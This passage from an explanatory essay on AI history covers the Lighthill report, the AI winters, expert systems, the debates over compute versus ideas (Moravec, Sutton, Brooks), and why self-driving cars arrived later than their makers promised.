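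Lighthill admired one recent success, SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in fluent English and move the blocks on request. But a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to widen the subject. Winograd later said that the program's famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program had never been robust, even on the subject of blocks.

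Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group at Edinburgh, complained in the same volume that Lighthill had not consulted leading researchers in the United States, where the AI effort was at least twenty times as large as Britain's. He also thought Lighthill had mistaken the field's equipment for its subject. Michie saw robots as tools for developing a future theory of intelligence, much as engineers use wind tunnels to study aerodynamics, which applies to both aeroplanes and birds.

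John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, argued in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out the field's own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving. He added that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" was by definition a device for reducing it. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used no AI. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would be harder. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still, he wrote, and AI was "not nearly ready" for it.

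He also criticized his own side. He said too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which they got a computer to do something new and published a paper saying so without explaining how the program worked. He thought the field had achieved only moderate success so far.

McCarthy was right that Lighthill had misdescribed the field, but researchers had not overcome the combinatorial explosion, even though they had known about it from the start. Lighthill reported that people who studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with a large base of knowledge before 2000. That view held up much better than the predictions some scientists had sent him, which included an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s.

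According to an introduction that a computing history site later added to the report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. The introduction describes Lighthill's survey as a search for an unbiased view, but the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory.

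### Was there a first winter?

American AI depended heavily on ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford and without formal competition for the money. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work not directly related to military needs, and the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA. Haigh attributes this to Vietnam-era worries about military power over universities. The restriction would have reduced funding for open-ended AI research regardless of how well the research was going.

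Wikipedia's chronology dates DARPA's cuts to academic AI to 1973–74. It also lists the agency's frustration with a speech-understanding programme at Carnegie Mellon University between 1971 and 1975. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), a later article in Haigh's series, calls the speech systems that Raj Reddy built there "startlingly capable", and Reddy shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994. The programme is therefore a poor example of technical failure, though its systems may have done much less than DARPA hoped.

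Haigh argues more broadly that the AI community grew throughout the supposed winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the idea of a general AI winter came from the few famous laboratories that had relied on large, informal grants, because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, he conceded that those laboratories had a funding "frost".

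This is good evidence against a general collapse of interest, but it doesn't measure funding, which can fall while membership grows. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 2,388 to 15,121 over the decade, so some of SIGART's growth probably came from the growth of computing as a whole. The count of phrases in books doesn't distinguish books that attack AI from books that praise it. Neither measure is much use for Britain, where confidence clearly did fall.

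Even so, Haigh seems right on the main point. The standard account exaggerates a real loss of funding in Britain and at several elite American laboratories into a worldwide failure of AI. Researchers also kept changing their methods. Because general reasoning programs had disappointed, they put more effort into representing knowledge, roughly as Lighthill's examples of success would have suggested.

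### Expert systems

The boom of the 1980s grew out of that change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create Dendral, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgment. To get these rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the error and asked the specialist what to change. Mycin, an early system, diagnosed blood infections.

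The best-known commercial success was XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer manufacturer DEC, whose customers ordered machines in many combinations of parts. The program, which started with 480 rules, turned each order into a workable configuration. It shortened delivery times by months, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

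Such programs were brittle. In an invented example, one rule adds a controller to any order that includes a disk drive but no controller. The program repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions hold and applies one. Each rule is easy to understand, but all of them act on the same order, so changing one can alter when others apply. A new kind of drive may need several new rules and exceptions to old ones, and the program has no rule for a situation nobody foresaw.

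The rules therefore needed constant attention. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems and their infrastructure. This was probably still a bargain for DEC. Even at $200,000 a person, a high estimate for the time, the staff would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. But DEC was a large computer company with plenty of suitable staff. Haigh writes that most customers struggled to build the skills they needed, and that firms which had bought software to replace scarce experts found themselves hiring new experts to maintain it. Relational databases also began with bold academic ideas and university start-ups, but they became a huge industry, so hype alone can't explain why expert systems failed.

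Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which he led from 1983, tried to overcome brittleness by writing down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. By Haigh's account, he got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became the general learner Lenat had in mind. It is probably the closest anyone has come to scaling up hand-written knowledge, and it suggests that adding more of the wrong ingredient does not help much. It is weaker evidence about methods that learn from data.

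The hardware business suffered as well. Many AI programs used a language called Lisp, and two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Wikipedia dates the collapse of that market to 1987. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, cheap computers supplanted expert systems and later gave neural-network researchers the power they needed. The makers of Lisp machines therefore lost their market while computers in general were improving quickly.

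### Japan's project and DARPA's self-driving vehicle

Governments had joined the boom partly out of fear. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that could draw logical inferences and work with ordinary language, according to the history site Brewminate. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for something like a space shuttle programme for knowledge systems. Britain started the Alvey programme, and Europe started ESPRIT. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

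DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mostly needed better hardware, which the programme would also pay for. That assumption looks a lot like the strict version of today's scaling hypothesis, except that the faster machines would mainly run rules that people had written. Whether more computing power could have rescued such programs is a separate question. DARPA chose self-driving vehicles as a test case and promised Congress military applications.

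In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told an AI conference what might go wrong. In his worst case, which he thought unlikely, the autonomous vehicles would "fail to roll" within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would give up, the start-ups would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

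DARPA abandoned its Autonomous Land Vehicle, part of the Strategic Computing programme, at the end of 1987. The programme's speech recognition work had gone well, but most of its other projects had disappointed, and Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure. New spending on AI under the programme ended in 1988, according to Wikipedia. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* reports that Jack Schwartz oversaw the move away from expert systems as head of DARPA's computing office. The agency turned to high-performance numerical computing instead. Its vehicle research still had lasting value, because DARPA had also paid for work at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab that became a foundation for later self-driving research.

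### Progress during the second winter

Haigh has no doubt that this winter was real and thinks it lasted about two decades. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. Grants became harder to get, though he found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses. The winter may have been mainly British and American, since South Korea's AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

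Technical progress held up much better than funding or confidence. Haigh's *Between the Booms* describes a group at IBM, led by Fred Jelinek, that had stopped trying to write down the rules of English. Its program estimated from a large body of text which words were likely to follow others, and used those estimates to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed during an antitrust case. By 1984 the program could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although each sentence took a mainframe all night. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take dictation. In the late 1980s, some twenty years after ALPAC had seen no prospect of a useful translation system, IBM applied the same statistical approach to translation, with what Haigh calls spectacular results.

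IBM did not call this work AI, which helps to explain why the field could seem stalled while machines were getting better at things its founders had wanted them to do. Expert systems also survived under other names. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic", and it became central to network security.

Neural networks progressed more slowly, but they also became useful. Lighthill wrote in 1972 that machine recognition of handwritten characters seemed completely out of reach. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines that read cheques.

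## Would more computing power have prevented the winters?

The networks that read cheques in 1996 developed from an idea that most of the field had dropped 25 years earlier, and they ran on much faster machines. The old ideas may have been sound, and researchers may have given up before computers were fast enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument as early as 1976, as a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford.

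### Moravec's case

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories. One simple operation on a million-pixel image, such as subtracting the local average from every point, would take the PDP-10 about 160 seconds. He estimated that the visual system does 10,000 such operations a second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, also put the shortfall at a factor of about a million.

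He thought this shortfall was distorting the whole field. He claimed that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, but researchers lacked the computing power to run them, so they were looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane with a feeble engine, and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." He expected that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human equivalence.

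McCarthy disagreed in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that the claim about brute-force solutions was "simply false". He also noted that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should be able to fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision needed only processing power, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture.

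This is a good objection, because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. But hardly anyone gets a vision program right the first time. A researcher who waits two days for each result can try fewer than 200 versions a year, while a machine a thousand times faster would give each result in under three minutes. Moravec wanted more power partly so that people could compare rival schemes by experiment. McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

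*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) based a new estimate on the retina, whose function is comparatively well understood. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

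The estimate depends heavily on the method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had started at a trillion operations per second, moved to 10 trillion in the 1980s, and reached 100 trillion when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by neuron count. His hardware forecast was better than these revisions might suggest. He expected a home computer to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030, and a $2,000 graphics card released in 2025 does about 100 trillion operations per second, though only on the repetitive arithmetic that suits such cards. He also expected developers to train programs on far larger machines and then copy the results into cheap ones, which is roughly how companies now build and sell AI.

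Moravec's most important point about the winters is that AI researchers got little benefit from faster computers. By his account, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1960s a laboratory paid a few million dollars for a machine of roughly that speed, and in the mid-1980s a researcher could buy one for $10,000. Falling prices gave the field more computers instead of faster ones. Moravec somewhat overstates the stagnation, because people shared the early machines, and he estimated in 1976 that sharing left each user with about a tenth of a machine's power. Even so, if he is broadly right, the winters are weak evidence about a field whose compute is growing quickly, as AI's is now.

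### How far a faster machine can search

The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill blamed limits what more computing power can achieve. If each step of a plan has b options, a machine k times faster can look log(k)/log(b) steps further ahead in the same time.

| Options per step | Extra steps with 1,000 times the speed | Extra steps with a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
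| 6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Suppose, generously, that a 1-MIPS machine could check one plan per instruction. With ten options per step, it would get through most of the 11-step plans in a day. A machine a million times faster would get through most of the 17-step plans in the same time, but would take about 32 billion years to check every 30-step plan. If a rule of thumb reduced the ten options to two, the original machine could check all the 30-step plans in 18 minutes. For long problems, then, a good rule for ignoring options would help far more than any plausible increase in speed, but somebody has to find that rule.

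In chess, a few extra steps of search are enough. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but a program can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. In the best case, this reduces the effective number of options to about six, so a millionfold speedup lets the program search nearly eight half-moves further instead of four. The program can also score a position without playing the game to its end, so looking a little further usually helps.

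In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that better search would not be enough for master-level chess, which would probably have to wait for programs that recognised patterns of position. He had bet £250 on progress by 1978. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching 200 million positions a second, about fourteen half-moves deep. Moravec credits forty years of progress in computer chess to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

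Theorem proving is harder, since half a proof may be worthless, but extra computing power helped there too. In 1996 a program called EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years, and it's hard to imagine a 1970s laboratory giving up its main computer for that long.

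### Which old methods could compute have rescued?

Speech recognition is the clearest success. IBM's statistical program of 1984 worked but was far too slow, a problem that faster computers solve. Moravec describes something similar in programs that read printed text. On 10-MIPS computers, they used hand-built detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Above 100 MIPS, learning from examples became worthwhile, and programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces this way.

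More computing power would not have enabled a single-layer perceptron to represent the exclusive-or function. It also would not have made the six rules of the 1954 translation program enough for a working translator. If DEC's XCON had no rule for a new kind of drive, a faster machine would have produced the same bad configuration sooner. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative came close to testing whether more computing power would help, and the results were mostly disappointing.

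A faster PDP-10 would not have persuaded Congress to lift its restrictions on military research funding. In the 1980s, much faster machines might have produced useful speech recognition and neural networks some years earlier, which could have made the second winter less severe. They probably wouldn't have saved the expert-systems industry.

### Rerunning a network from 1989

Two sets of experiments separate the effects of compute from those of ideas more directly. The first concerns a network that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained to read handwritten postal digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5.0% of the 2,007 test digits.

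In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at the car-maker Tesla, rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to have disappeared, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 4.09% of them. He then asked how much someone with 2022 knowledge could improve the network without changing its size.

He changed how the program scored errors and adjusted its parameters, shifted the training images by up to a pixel to create more variety, and randomly switched off some units during training, a technique called dropout. He also tried the old methods with about seven times as many images. Finally, he combined the new methods with the larger set of images.

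| Error on the test digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods close to those of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes and made training take nearly four times as long. The extra data removed about a third, but in that run the network processed about 30 times as many images, counting repeats. On this problem, then, better ideas reduced errors more and needed less extra computation. The largest single gain came from shifting the images, a technique somebody could have thought of in 1989.

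The Sun workstation used in the original run had a speed of about 10 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS PDP-10 might have trained the same network in about a month. For this task, researchers in the 1970s mainly lacked a set of labelled digits and a known way to train networks with several layers. A faster computer might have helped them find that method sooner, but they could have used it without one.

Karpathy still thought that in 1989 he would soon have been stuck without a bigger computer. He had run out of easy improvements, and further large gains would probably have required a larger network. He also had an unfair advantage over researchers in 1989, because other people had since spent decades finding out which tricks work, often by running many experiments on faster machines.

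### Modern chess programs on old computers

The second set of experiments uses chess, where ratings make progress easy to measure. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. He limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which computers could have examined that many.

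Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 MIPS, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run at 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary PC could therefore have played at the world champion's level three years before a supercomputer did. Hippke estimates that the advantage of modern chess algorithms equals two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

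This weakens one of Moravec's arguments. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and took this as support for the estimate because he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But if 68 MIPS is enough to play like Kasparov, Deep Blue's speed is better evidence of how inefficiently it searched than of how much computing a human player does.

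Running new programs on old machines could exaggerate the value of ideas, or understate it if programmers have tuned the new programs for large computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore proposed comparing old and new programs on both old and new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. Hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the improvement, depending on which ratings he used.

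In a comparison over a longer period, algorithms accounted for more of the improvement in computer chess. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a modern server, drawing 18 and winning none. The result implied that about 200 times more compute had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. That was 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on a 1994 PC and Stockfish on a modern one, which left 77% for algorithms.

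These percentages depend on the order of the changes. An old program gains less and less from extra speed, and a better program may use the same speed more effectively. In Hippke's first test, Stockfish 8 gained roughly 50 points per doubling of compute between 1994 and modern hardware, whereas Rebel gained about 36. The tests are not closely comparable, but they suggest that better ideas and more compute each make the other more valuable. The advantage of modern algorithms also shrinks on the slowest computers, where no program can do much. The Stockfish team finds out which changes work by playing new versions against old ones, so part of the gain counted as ideas in these tests came from running many games.

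### What changed in 2012

Neural networks returned to the centre of AI through ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network later named AlexNet. Its five best guesses all missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed.

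AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the digit reader of 1989, and training it took roughly seven million times as much arithmetic. At the speed of the Sun workstation, the training would have taken more than 50,000 years. Krizhevsky did it in under a week on two graphics cards sold for video games. The training set had 1.2 million photographs, about 165 times as many images as LeCun's group had used. Since the photographs were also larger and in colour, they contained nearly 100,000 times as much raw data.

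The data cannot explain AlexNet's lead over the other entrants, because they had the same photographs. Winning error rates in the two previous contests were 28% and 26%, so hand-designed features were improving only slowly on much the same data. Owning a graphics card was not enough either, since any competitor could have bought one. AlexNet's basic design came from the 1980s, but it included some important improvements. One was a rule, now common, that a unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive, which made a smaller test network learn about six times faster. Another was dropout, which helped to stop a network with 60 million parameters from simply memorising the photographs.

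Compute therefore grew by a factor of millions, data by a factor of hundreds to 100,000 depending on how one counts, and the speed of learning by a factor of perhaps six. Dropout was a separate gain that is hard to express as a factor. Compute probably determined when the breakthrough could happen, but it doesn't deserve nearly all the credit just because it grew the most, since the network would have failed without the data or a way to prevent memorising. AlexNet is also evidence against the view that the biggest computer always wins, because three people at a university beat everyone else with hardware that a keen gamer could afford.

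### Sutton and Brooks on the lesson of history

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that computation beats hand-built knowledge. Sutton (2019) describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, which helps for a while and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

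Sutton attributes the mistake to the length of a research project. Over a few years compute seems nearly fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period compute becomes much cheaper, and the hand-built parts get in the way. This describes expert systems well, but it fits general theorem provers less clearly. They relied on search and had little human knowledge built in, yet they still ran into the combinatorial explosion. The lesson applies only to methods that keep improving with more compute, and researchers often find out which those are only after trying them.

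Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared, since people still design the networks, choose the training procedure and label the data. His main example was the convolutional network, the type that both LeCun's group and Krizhevsky used. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image by applying the same small detector at every position. He thought that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

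Brooks also argued that networks performed worse because of what people had left out of them. One network trained for driving had classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He wrote that people don't make that mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. More broadly, he objected that networks needed far more examples than people do, that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that chips were improving more slowly. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

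Brooks is right about how much human work these systems contain, and Sutton partly concedes the point, since his essay mentions that modern vision networks use convolution. But the value of built-in knowledge depends on how much compute and data are available. Karpathy tried replacing the convolutional digit reader with a tiny vision transformer, which has much less knowledge about images built in, and couldn't get it to do as well. Google researchers had found in 2020 that large vision transformers could match or beat convolutional networks, but only after training on many millions of images. This is close to the pattern Sutton described. Built-in knowledge helps most when data and compute are scarce, as they were when most of the old AI programs were written.

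Brooks's economic argument has held up less well. He called ever more expensive training an unsustainable way to make progress, but companies kept paying for it and the models kept improving. He was right that the largest experiments would become too expensive for university departments.

Sutton does not accept today's language models as proof of his lesson. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) presents him as believing that they are a dead end. In the version of his argument that Patel finds strongest, the models cannot learn on the job, so we will need a new architecture however much we scale them. A system that could learn on the job wouldn't need a separate training phase. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel's later reflection, lists other objections, including that language models use compute inefficiently, depend on human data that cannot keep growing, and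 lack a true model of the world.

This is more consistent with Sutton's 2019 essay than it may seem. He wrote that he wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Text written by people is full of what they have discovered, so a model that learns by imitating it arguably repeats the old mistake on a huge scale. Patel answers that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. Models that began by imitating human mathematics have since produced original proofs, which supports him. But the proofs don't answer Sutton's point about learning on the job, since a model can prove a new theorem without any change to its parameters.

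## Why did self-driving cars take so much longer than promised?

In the few years after AlexNet's success in 2012, carmakers and technology companies promised self-driving cars by dates between 2017 and 2021, and they missed nearly all of those dates. AlexNet had made it easy to believe that computers would soon see well enough to drive. There had also been early successes with experimental vehicles, which had been driving themselves since the 1980s in favourable conditions and with engineers on board.

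### Thirty years of demonstrations

In October 1986 Carnegie Mellon's DARPA-funded Navlab, a Chevrolet van full of computers, made its first run using on-board vision. *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (Thorpe and Kanade, 1987) describes its route as a narrow, winding asphalt path through a park, with leaves, shadows and puddles. When something blocked the path, the van drove around it or, if there was no room, stopped and waited.

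Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, chose an easier road and a much higher speed. His *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015) explains that the autobahn was visually simple by design. It had no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights, and its curves followed a known formula. In 1987 his group's five-ton van drove itself at 96 km/h, its top speed, on a stretch of autobahn not yet open to the public. By his account, this was about ten times better than any other vehicle guided by computer vision.

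Two long journeys followed in 1995. In July, the Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). They worked the throttle and brake, and took the wheel when the program failed in low sun, in shadows or where lane markings were missing. In November, Dickmanns's group traveled between Munich and Odense, Denmark, in a Mercedes that controlled its own steering and speed for more than 1,600 km and reached 180 km/h, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. Its longest unbroken stretch was about 160 km, but on average it needed a reset about every 9 km. A human also had to trigger each of its 400 lane changes, because the car couldn't see behind it.

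DARPA's first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. DARPA (2014) reports that 15 vehicles started and the best travelled 7.5 miles. In the second race, 18 months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. Stanford's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of 19 mph.

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, robot cars had to obey traffic rules in a mock city in California, driving among one another and cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 teams finished. According to DARPA, Carnegie Mellon's winning car, Boss, took just over four hours, and Stanford's Junior crossed the line 19 minutes after it.

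In less than four years, the best result improved from 5% of a desert course to a complete mock city course with traffic. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected driverless taxis quite soon, but the races left out much of what makes real city driving hard. The desert courses had no ordinary traffic, and the mock city had no pedestrians or traffic lights.

Google hired leading members of both winning teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), Google's founders challenged the engineers to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. Gizmodo Australia reported that the team finished the first route in December 2009 and all ten by the middle of 2010.

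Completing a route once is easier than it sounds if the team can keep trying. A car that needs help at random, once every 50 miles on average, has about a 14% chance of covering 100 miles without any. It should therefore succeed after about seven attempts on average, despite being too unreliable to ride in unsupervised.

In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in one of Google's prototypes. Waymo (2016) calls this the world's first fully self-driven car ride.

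### The promises and what became of them

By then, executives were giving dates. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said at the TED conference in 2015 that his team was working towards a launch by 2020, according to 9to5Google. He said he wanted to make sure that his 11-year-old son, who would soon be old enough for a driving licence, wouldn't need one. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), quotes an article in The Ringer that lists promises by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Ford and General Motors made similar promises.

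| Year | Who | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Urmson, Google | Self-driving technology on the market | 2020 |
| 2015 | Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy | 2017 |
| 2016 | Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| 2016 | Ford | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 |
| 2017 | Musk, Tesla | People can safely sleep in a self-driving Tesla | About 2019 |
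| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 |
| 2019 | Musk, Tesla | A million cars that need nobody to pay attention | 2020 |

Urmson came closest. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The industry calls this Level 4, meaning that the car drives itself within a limited area and set of conditions. The Ringer took Musk's 2019 promise to mean Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a person could. Level 5 is much harder, and Tesla didn't have even a Level 4 taxi by the deadline. In 2019 Brooks had correctly predicted that Tesla would have no truly driverless taxis at the end of 2020.

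By 2019 Urmson, who was then running the self-driving start-up Aurora, had become more cautious and said that driverless cars would enter general use over 30 to 50 years. A commenter on Brooks's post pointed out that Urmson also expected small-scale deployments, with tens of thousands of vehicles, within five years. He was about right on the timing of these deployments, but his number was far too high. In May 2025 Waymo said it had more than 1,500 vehicles.

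The researchers' forecasts were more accurate than those of most of the executives. In 1995 Pomerleau's group said fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, which was somewhat optimistic. In 2015 Pomerleau thought commercial vehicles were probably another five or ten years off, and Waymo's Phoenix service opened five years later.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, more than enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.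 The safety driver, whose job was to catch such mistakes, was looking at a phone. Uber suspended its tests, and in 2020 it sold the self-driving unit to Aurora.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed with billions of dollars, closed in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further, and by 2023 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise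 then halted its driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business.

These years look like a small AI winter in funding and confidence. Technical progress continued, as it had in the 1990s, and Waymo carried passengers without a driver throughout the period when Argo and Cruise failed.

### Rare situations and other people

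Driving has a long tail of rare situations that together make up much of its difficulty. In the Cruise accident, the software had to recognise that a person thrown from another car was now underneath the car it was driving, and few engineers would have thought to test for that. When a reader told Brooks how well Tesla's system handled a Massachusetts highway, he replied that good average performance doesn't cover the edge cases, and that these were delaying deployment.

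A long tail of rare situations makes testing inefficient. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of awkward situation, that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, and that it fails every time until engineers fix the problem. Together, these situations cause a failure about every 1,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles will encounter only about 950 kinds. If the engineers fix all 950, the car will still fail about every 1,100 miles. After 10 million miles of testing, they will have seen and fixed about 6,300 kinds, but the car will still fail about every 2,700 miles.

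The example is too pessimistic about a system that can generalize. A person who has never seen a mattress fall off a lorry still knows to avoid it. Dwarkesh Patel has raised the argument that much of the delay came from having to give cars robust perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, such as somebody waving traffic down the road. If so, the long tail of rare situations took so much work partly because the cars of the time generalized badly.

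Many of the rare situations involve other people. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) describes road users who change their minds, run red lights and make up their own rules. In one of Urmson's examples, a woman in an electric wheelchair was chasing a duck around the road. A car can measure where she is, but it also has to estimate where she will be in three seconds, which may depend on what the car does. The car can't always wait until it is certain, or it will sit at a busy junction indefinitely, but if it moves too readily, it will eventually hit someone.

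Human drivers also use signals that the early systems did not use. Brooks complained in 2019 that Tesla's software did not seem to detect brake lights or turn signals, and relied only on where other cars were and how they were moving. A driver who sees a turn signal knows what a car is likely to do before it starts to turn. The first demonstrations avoided most of this problem by using empty roads, and the autobahn reduced it because everyone was travelling in the same direction.

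### The price of a mistake

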